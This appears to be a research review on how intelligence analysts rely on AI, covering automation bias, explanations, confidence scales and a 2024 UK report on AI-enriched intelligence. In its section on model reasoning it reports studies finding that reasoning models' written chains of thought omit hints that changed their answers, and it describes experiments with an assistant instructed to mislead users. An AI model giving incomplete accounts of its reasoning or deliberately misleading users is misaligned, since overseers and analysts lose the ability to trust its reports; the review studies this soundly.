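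Those other steps can also get slower, because someone has to review all the extra code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes reviewers who cannot keep up and, as they tire, review code superficially or skip reviews. At one company that aimed to double its output, AI review largely replaced human review. But among the developers surveyed, those who used AI reviewers were no less likely than others to struggle with the volume.

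An intelligence agency could run into the same limit. If its analysts used AI to draft twice as many assessments but the agency had no more senior staff to approve them, those staff would have to spend half as long on each draft or leave half the drafts waiting.

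## When do people trust an AI too much or too little?

People trust an AI too much when they accept its wrong answers, and too little when they reject its right ones. The same person can do both. A senior analyst who now has twice as many AI-written drafts to approve may let a mistranslation through, then later strike out a sound conclusion because it surprised her. Neither raising nor lowering her overall trust in the AI would have prevented both errors.

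### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. The two often go together, but an analyst may distrust a translation model and still use it because no linguist is on shift. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on an AI at the right moments. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) cites several meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many studies, that cast doubt on the assumed link between trust and reliance.

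If GCHQ surveyed its analysts about a new tool and found that their trust in it had risen, it still wouldn't know whether they were catching more or fewer of the tool's mistakes.

Most of these ideas are older than language models and come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) credits two papers in particular. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (relying on unreliable automation) from disuse (neglecting automation that works). In 2004 Lee and See argued for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. They thought it depended on understanding what a system is for, how well it performs and how it works.

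Both too much and too little trust have contributed to deaths in military settings. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed, as did a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of too little trust. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, by the paper's account, rejecting the ship's own correct identification of it as civilian.

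### Measuring appropriate reliance

Two figures show how well a person relies on an AI: the share of its correct advice that she accepts and the share of its wrong advice that she corrects. Neither means much alone. For example, someone who accepts everything the AI says will accept all of its correct advice, but will correct none of its mistakes.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. A trusting analyst accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones, so she gets 76 plus 6, or 82, cases right. A wary analyst accepts 75 per cent of the right answers and corrects 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so he gets 60 plus 12, or 72. He catches twice as many of the AI's mistakes as she does, but he rejects 20 of its right answers.

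The table shows how many cases each analyst would get right with a worse or a better AI, to the nearest whole number. It also includes a discerning analyst, who accepts the AI's right answers as readily as the trusting analyst and corrects its wrong ones as often as the wary analyst.

| AI alone | Trusting analyst | Wary analyst | Discerning analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63 | 68 | 78 |
| 80 | 82 | 72 | 88 |
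| 95 | 92 | 74 | 93 |

The wary analyst does better than the trusting one only if the AI is right less than 60 per cent of the time. Once the AI is right more than about 86 per cent of the time, the trusting analyst does worse than the AI alone, because the right answers she rejects outnumber the wrong ones she corrects. When the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, even the discerning analyst would do slightly better by accepting all its answers.

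Advice to trust AI more, or less, can therefore be right for one system but wrong for its replacement a year later. People who get better at telling right answers from wrong ones can use that skill with any system, so appropriate reliance is a better aim than more trust.

The table assumes that people's habits stay the same as the AI improves, which is probably too optimistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. With a better AI, the trusting analyst might correct fewer than 30 per cent of its mistakes.

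The share of advice people accept can also overstate how well they use it, because it includes answers they would have reached anyway. In many recent experiments, researchers therefore record a person's own answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

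Suppose an analyst and an AI agree on the right answer in 65 cases out of 100. In another 15, only the AI is right, and she switches to its answer in 9, so her relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. In another 10, only she is right, and she keeps her answer in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 70 per cent. She ends up with the right answer in 74 of the 80 cases where the AI was right. Counting all 74 as accepted advice would give an acceptance rate of 93 per cent, even though she already had the right answer in 65 of them.

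### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias in national security, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the UK, the US, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

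People with the least background in AI changed their answers after the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people become overconfident about AI when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they learn more.

The curve counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so a lower rate could mean better judgement or stubbornness. Another result supports better judgement. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that fixed a mistake rather than creating one rose with their background in AI, from about half to nearly 70 per cent. But few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

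Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as sex, practice scores and background in AI.

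Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials. This figure probably overstates disuse, because it counts everyone who did not switch answers, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer already matched the advice.

A language model can argue for an answer as well as recommend it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, and told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the student's group, the model defended the right answer in all, none or half of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

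In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation and adapted somewhat. In the last conversation, 95 per cent of those with the reliable assistant adopted its answer, compared with 61 per cent of those whose assistant had just been wrong four times in a row. They had felt unsure about that last question, which made them easier to persuade. Students later rated the unreliable assistant at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, which means many had relied on a system they did not trust.

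Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people who had feedback followed helpful models 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. People without feedback followed helpful models 38 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 per cent, so a good record gave a model no advantage. The quality of the arguments did not help much either. In the first experiment, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one.

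Access to AI can also stop people admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without AI, but only 3 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In another, the average confidence score rose from 30 to 76 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

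That is a worrying result for intelligence analysts, because "we do not have the evidence to say" is often the correct assessment.

Expertise offers some protection against trusting an AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

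### Rejecting right advice

Experiments with an AI that is designed to be wrong can make over-reliance seem like the only problem, because they give people little good advice to reject. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance, though it varied widely with context.

Doctors may have trusted an AI too little in a 2024 trial with 50 participants. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who couldn't scored 74. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Some doctors may have ignored the model's good suggestions, although others may have asked it the wrong questions.

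Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that stronger AI makes this mistake easier to make. They tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, which specialists supplied with their own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and no human hints, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

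The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong because they did not match the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked their own work, they found subtle errors, and after they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case. An expert who rejected any answer that disagreed with her own calculation would have discarded correct results. Anyone measuring her reliance against the original solutions would have counted those rejections as correct.

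Chandra and colleagues did not study how often physicists accept an AI's answer, so their results don't show how common the mistake is. The results also don't justify deferring to AI in general. GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, solved only 21 of the same problems, and some of the errors by models weaker than Astra would have been obvious to an expert. A physicist who had learned to accept Astra's answers would need to be more cautious with GLM's.

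What vindicated Astra was that someone could redo the calculation. Intelligence analysts can rarely settle a disagreement with an AI that way.

### What changes in intelligence work

Any accuracy figure is less reliable in intelligence work because adversaries try to deceive the agencies. A translation model might be right 95 per cent of the time on ordinary messages, but a hostile state can choose wording that confuses it or plant messages for it to find. The mistakes would then occur where they do the most damage. Even a correct translation can mislead the analyst if, for example, a salesman falsely writes "we shipped the parts" because he suspects that someone is reading. The analyst has to judge the salesman's honesty separately from the model's accuracy.

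People seem to be poor at recognising when an AI is deliberately deceiving them. Jones and colleagues asked students with the always-wrong assistant to rate two explanations for its behaviour on a seven-point scale of likelihood. On average, the students gave 5.7 to honest errors and 5.9 to someone having instructed the assistant to mislead them. The second explanation was the true one. This matters because an analyst can deal with honest errors by checking more of the output, while a system that an adversary has tampered with may have to be taken out of service.

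Analysts also get little feedback, and a handful of resolved cases is weak evidence of a system's accuracy. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of getting five out of five cases right. The resolved cases may also be a biased sample, like the messages the filter let through to the analyst investigating the trading company.

Secrecy makes it harder for analysts to learn from others' experience. An analyst who discovers that a model misreads a certain dialect may not be free to tell a colleague on another operation, and outside researchers can't test the model on the classified material. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on AI in medical education, reports that people defer to automation more as its output becomes harder to verify. Analysts may likewise rely on AI more when they can't easily check its output.

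The evidence suggests that higher stakes make people only modestly more careful. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They consulted the AI a little less, and correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. They declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without money at stake and 41 per cent among people who had money at stake but no AI. Larger stakes, such as those in a decision to stop a ship, might have more effect. But urgent decisions leave less time for checking, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched more often in the harder rounds.

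How much an analyst should rely on an AI also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example with an AI that is right 80 times in 100, the trusting analyst accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, while the wary analyst accepts 8 and rejects 20. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the wary analyst does less damage despite getting ten fewer cases right. If the AI's right answers were warnings of an attack, the trusting analyst would do less damage, because rejecting a right answer would mean missing a real threat.

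### Remedies

Training is the obvious remedy, and the West Point result is encouraging. The cadets, who study military technology and learn to work with AI, also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested. The same description made almost no difference to the civilians.

But Kahn and colleagues can't show that training was the cause. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy and get in may differ from others in ways the adjustment did not cover. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some trainee analysts to a course, then compare their reliance on AI with that of the other trainees. The course might need to cover the analysts' own limits as well as the AI's, since *Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimate their own competence can rely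 on AI less appropriately.

Displaying the AI's confidence ought to help if the confidence is well calibrated. If an AI gives 50 answers with 95 per cent confidence and 50 with 65 per cent, and is right about as often as those figures imply, it will make about 20 mistakes, 17 or 18 of them among the less confident answers. An analyst with time to check only half of the answers would know to check the less confident ones.

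Raees and Papangelis's summary of remedies includes only one experiment on showing users a model's uncertainty, which found no effect. People may ignore the numbers or not know how to use them. An agency would also have to confirm that the model's confidence is calibrated on the agency's own material, because a model that is well calibrated on news reports may not be on slang in intercepted messages.

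Prompting people to decide first has better support. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis list it and second opinions among the methods with positive results. Explanations are the remedy researchers have tried most often, but the results are more mixed.

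However, deciding first doesn't always stop people from following bad advice. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and in Jones and colleagues' all answered before they saw any advice, and many still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Deciding first also takes time, so an analyst can do it before she reads the AI's draft of a final assessment, but not for each of 200,000 messages. And if the AI is usually better than she is, committing to an answer may make her slower to accept a correction.

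It is also unclear how well these findings apply to professionals. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers doing short online tasks outside their own field. About a third of the experiments used a simulated AI, and few followed people's reliance over time. CHART could help fill these gaps if GCHQ let researchers study trained analysts who use the same system for months.

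Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such a study should include feedback, which an agency can provide without waiting to see how current events turn out. It could mix old cases with known outcomes into an analyst's normal work, give her correct AI advice on some and wrong advice on others, and tell her afterwards how she did. If she recorded her own answer each time before seeing the advice, the agency could also calculate her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The old cases would have to resemble current ones, including some in which an adversary had tried to deceive the agency. Otherwise, she would learn to trust the system based on cases unlike those in her real work.

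## Do explanations help people judge what an AI tells them?

Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is right. They are more useful when they give people something to check. But "explanation" can mean several things, and an analyst who asks a system why it disagrees with her could receive any of them.

The system may write a reason, for example that the trading company has probably delivered the parts because its staff discuss a finished shipment. It may instead show her evidence, such as the six messages that support the claim. She might also want an account of the model's internal workings that shows which parts of the input changed its output and how. A reason can be convincing even when the answer is wrong, and evidence can be genuine but too limited to support a conclusion. An accurate account of the model's workings might show only that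 something irrelevant determined the answer.

### Written reasons

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested researchers' hope that explanations would help people and AI correct each other's mistakes. They used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

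Language models have since made explanations easy to produce. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much people learn from these explanations. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the letter it picks.

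When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

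Plain statements of doubt worked better in a second experiment, where some explanations began with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An analyst could still benefit by sending a doubtful translation to a linguist. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5, are old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

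Newer experiments have mostly found the same. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without meaningfully improving their accuracy. People who saw only the predictions were fairly selective, following correct ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and more persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

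Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants, who were shown an AI's answers, half of them right. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60 per cent of the right ones and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who also read an argument for the answer accepted more of both, 74 and 58 per cent. Those who read arguments for and against it accepted 68 per cent of the right answers and only 47 per cent of the wrong ones.

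Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. People who saw the model's full step-by-step reasoning were just as accurate overall, at 60 per cent. Each group also had only 25 people, so a seven-point drop in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be chance.

Two-sided explanations are still worth testing on analysts. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025), which sets common standards for UK intelligence assessments, already expects analysts to evaluate competing hypotheses.

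*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with a much more encouraging result. It tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a model's answer with an explanation agreed with 89 per cent of its right answers and answered correctly on 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong. For people who saw only the answer, the figures were 62.5 and 27.5 per cent. Overall, people answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly with the explanation and 48.5 per cent without it.

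The type of question probably explains much of the difference. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. Someone who never learned the relevant physics can't check an argument about an engineering problem that way. Likewise, an analyst can check a model's argument about six messages in front of her, but not its claim about a dialect she doesn't speak.

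She also has to want to find the errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning with planted flaws and found that they trusted the reasoning mainly when they agreed with its conclusion. The more they agreed, the fewer flaws they noticed. An analyst who already suspects the company may therefore be bad at checking reasons for suspecting it.

### Evidence to check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared the effects of explanations and of links to sources. In the experiment, 308 American adults answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a language model. They saw the model's answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows the percentage of their answers that matched the model's.

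| What participants saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67 | 78 |
| Answer and explanation | 78 | 83 |
| Answer and links | 73 | 68 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80 | 77 |

People agreed with the wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links alone led to more appropriate reliance, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the improvement on wrong answers.

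Whether to add the explanation depends on how accurate the model is. At these rates, if the model were right half the time, people would get 53 per cent of questions right with links alone and 52 per cent with both links and the explanation. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, they would get 69 per cent with links alone and 74 per cent with both. As with the trusting and wary analysts, agreeing more readily helps when the AI is usually right.

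Participants opened a link in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases, so the presence of links may have influenced them as much as the contents did. The presence of links would be a weak safeguard, because models can cite sources that don't exist or don't support their claims. The researchers had found that the links in this experiment were genuine and relevant.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026) also saw little checking in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a small study with 12 students and nine chatbots. The students' task was to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, but they clicked on references at most about 12 per cent of the time. They still gave most of the chatbots satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5.

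People check much more when the evidence is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two documents were available in the same window, and 64 per cent of participants opened both for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much of this difference came from reading them.

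Written explanations made no clear difference to how often people used the verdict, but they may have discouraged people from reading the documents. Among participants without an explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. An agency that wants its analysts to read the original messages might therefore show those messages before the model's summary.

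Evidence can also be a calculation. If an agent reports that a company made 37 shipments in March, the analyst needs to know which records it counted and how. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the steps of an analysis in a floating window. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the computer code, probably because the steps were easier to follow.

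Traceable evidence suits intelligence work because PHIA's standards require analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, including evidence that contradicts it. But citations lead only to material the system selected, so analysts can't use them to find a message that a filter wrongly discarded.

### What happened inside the model

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. For example, a note in a case file saying that the head of the desk believes the parts have arrived could lead the model to the same conclusion, while its written reasoning covers only shipping dates. An official who must give reasons for a decision could then pass on an explanation that had little to do with it.

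Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which tested for this kind of omission. The researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning often did not mention the hint. Training that rewards right answers does not by itself reward a complete account of how the model reached them.

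Developers have since replaced the models in that experiment, so its exact rates don't apply to current ones. But in May 2026, Palod and colleagues still treated the finding as a reason for caution. They cited other work in which the correctness of the written reasoning was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. They also noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to give users a summary of the reasoning, which puts the reader one step further from the computation.

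People are poor judges of whether an explanation describes the real process. Palod and colleagues generated the one-sided arguments with a different model from the one that had solved the problems. Participants rated 83 per cent of these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 57 per cent of the solving model's own reasoning. An analyst can still check written reasoning for contradictions or bad inferences, as she would a colleague's argument, but she shouldn't assume the reasoning is complete.

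Some methods test a model from the outside by changing the input and measuring the effect. Suppose a filter gives a message a relevance score of 0.82, and the score falls to 0.35 when someone removes the word "valves". The analyst learns that the word mattered, which may help her discover that the filter flags every message about plumbing, but she still doesn't know whether this message is about missiles. The method is also harder to use on a long assessment, where many combinations of words could affect each sentence.

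Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. Steyvers and colleagues cite 2023 work which found that a language model's internal state can be used to distinguish true statements from false ones. An agency could test such a signal and then use it to put a warning beside a doubtful translation. But researchers can't yet give an analyst a complete, readable account of why a large model reached a particular judgement.

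For now, the most practical form of explainability is probably the ability to check sources. A government official similarly told Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) that explainability for language models requires accurate citations that analysts can verify. Their report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examines how analysts should present intelligence that AI has helped to produce.

### Probability and confidence

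An analyst who understands an AI's output perfectly still has to convey how uncertain it is. British analysts do this with a standard scale of words, the Probability Yardstick. Defence Intelligence developed the original in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Term | Approximate probability |
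|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because an exact figure such as 57 per cent would suggest more precision than most judgements have. The scale leaves gaps between the ranges for the same reason. Its main benefit is that writer and reader attach roughly the same meaning to "likely".

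Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating reflects how sound the information and analysis behind a judgement are, and how quickly the situation could change. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst might put the chance of a delivery at 50 per cent but with low confidence, because one new message could change her estimate.

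AI developers usually use "confidence" to mean the probability that an answer is right. An AI output with "85 per cent confidence" therefore resembles a term on the yardstick, and doesn't indicate whether an analyst's confidence rating should be high or low. Someone who overlooks the difference could give a judgement a high confidence rating because the AI's score was high, even though the score was based on poor data.

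Ordinary users are confused about the word too. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans. Some took a chatbot's percentage as the chance that its response was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer.

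The same researchers then tested confidence labels and source indicators on 5,151 adults and found only small effects on trust and perceived accuracy. On average, participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.8 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.6. They trusted a percentage slightly less than a simple high or low label. Trained analysts would probably interpret such displays more consistently, but the ministers who read their reports may not have had that training.

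### The 2024 report on AI-enriched intelligence

The report by Hughes and colleagues is the most direct British study of this problem. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). The report uses the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models.

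Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed earlier work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented output from an AI classifier to discuss a fictional threat to an election.

The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish its cause, and they wanted other sources to confirm its findings before they took serious action. Their technical knowledge varied widely, and those with more of it led the discussion. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

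The exercise measured the officials' trust, so it can't show whether their caution was sensible or would have led them to reject good intelligence. The officials also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Hughes and colleagues argued that an agency which ignored useful AI tools could miss important patterns and so breach its own standard of considering all relevant information. But they opposed basing a major decision solely on a system that nobody can interpret.

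Their recommendations are meant to give decision-makers enough information without overwhelming them. PHIA should set standard terms for AI's limitations and decide when an assessment must mention that analysts used AI. The main text should remain readable to people without technical training, with further detail available on request. Decision-makers should have basic training and the option of a short expert briefing before important meetings. The report also called for a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems and a review of analysts' training needs.

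There is little public evidence of what followed the report. When it came out in April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" its findings, according to the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. The government changed after a general election that July. The guidance on uncertainty and the PHIA standards that the government published in March 2025 do not mention AI, although the agencies may have internal guidance that does.

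CETaS has continued to work on related questions. It worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organisation, to study whether AI can assess geopolitical events. Their 2025 report, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, concluded that the systems of the time still struggled to predict unforeseen crises. In January 2026, Knack, Shute and Ashurst reported in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that several factors were limiting both the supply of independent checks on AI systems and the demand for them. These limits matter for the proposed accreditation scheme, which would need people able to carry out such checks.

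### From a score to a minister

Hughes and colleagues describe how technical information shrinks as it moves towards a decision-maker. Analysts start with several measures of an AI system's performance and reduce them to two, accuracy and past consistency. They combine these into one rating of statistical confidence, which helps them word the final assessment. The following example applies this process to the trading company, with invented numbers.

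An AI system reads the company's messages and gives a score of 0.85 to the claim that the company has delivered the parts. If the score were a true probability, the yardstick's term would be "highly likely". To check, a technical team looks at 200 past cases with similar scores and known outcomes. The goods had arrived in 140 (70 per cent), so "likely" would be the better term.

In 50 of the 200 cases, the messages were mostly in Chinese, as in this one. The goods had arrived in only 24 of those 50, or 48 per cent, which would make delivery a "realistic possibility". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 35 and 61 per cent.

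The team then reduces its findings to the two measures, reporting that similar scores have been right 70 per cent of the time and that this figure has been stable for two years. Both statements are true, but they leave out the problem with Chinese messages. The analyst turns the two measures into a "moderate" rating. A colleague who sees only that word can't tell whether the system makes many mistakes or has had too little testing.

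The analyst then reads the six messages that the system cited, looking for confirmation. Suppose she starts from even odds and decides that the messages alone would make delivery 70 per cent likely. If she treats them and the score as independent, she gets a combined probability of about 84 per cent and returns to "highly likely". But the system had already used those messages in its score, so she has counted the same evidence twice.

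The minister reads that it is "highly likely" that the company has delivered the parts, and considers sanctions. The minister cannot tell from that phrase that the goods had arrived in only about half of the most similar past cases. A note saying that the analyst used AI would not reveal this either, although participants in the 2024 research generally thought such a note would be enough in most reports.

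The minister doesn't need the full test results. British assessments already include a short statement explaining their confidence rating, and the missing information would fit there. The analyst could write that the judgement depends heavily on an AI system with a poor record on Chinese messages, and that a linguist's review of the originals could change it.

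## How can an AI learn what a person is trying to do?

An AI system can translate every message correctly and cite each one, yet still answer a question the analyst did not ask. CHART's priority on shared understanding is meant to prevent this. It also covers AI that makes useful recommendations and adapts when the person's goal changes. The partners expect people to work in teams with several colleagues and several AI agents, where misunderstandings can arise in more ways.

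### Shared mental models

The idea has a long history in research on human teams. In *Shared Mental Models in Expert Team Decision Making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) argued that members of expert teams understand their task, their equipment and one another's roles in similar ways. For example, these shared mental models let a co-pilot start a checklist before the captain asks for it.

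In *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly missions on a computer flight simulator. Pairs who understood the task and their teamwork in more similar ways coordinated and performed better. Agreement isn't enough by itself, since two people can share a wrong idea of where the enemy is.

The person in a human-AI team has to do some of this work, by judging what background the AI has and lacks. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people and found that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with the AI, but no better by themselves. An agency that picks its best solo analysts to work with AI may therefore pick the wrong people. The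 study doesn't show whether training can improve this skill.

### A question that changes midway

Analysts' goals often change while they work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, observed and interviewed intelligence experts for a short guide, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023). The guide describes decisions under pressure as involving "constantly shifting goals as new crises come in".

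The guide also distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite, checkable answer that new information can provide. A mystery depends on human behaviour, so the analyst may never know the answer and can only work out which events to look for.

A puzzle can turn into a mystery, as it does in the imaginary investigation of the trading company. The analyst first has to find out whether the company has delivered the missile parts. At noon the minister learns from an ally that it has, and now wants to know whether sanctions would stop the trade or push it to another firm. The analyst now needs messages about the owner's debts, fears and friends in the business more than invoices and shipping dates. An AI that keeps ranking messages by their relevance to the delivery is still working on the first question, though its results may look as tidy as before.

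Some analysts told Dstl that working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A machine can learn a person's goal by watching what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it.

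The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal. Each time the person acts, it raises the probability of the goals that make that action more likely, then chooses its own action to maximise the expected reward. The person benefits when the robot guesses correctly, so she may choose a less efficient action that reveals her goal. A teacher does much the same when she works slowly through an easy example.

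The robot updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would act this way. Suppose an assistant thinks an analyst is equally likely to be tracing a company's owners or its shipments. The analyst opens a customs record. If 60 per cent of people tracing shipments would start there, but only 10 per cent of people tracing owners would, the probability that she is tracing shipments rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

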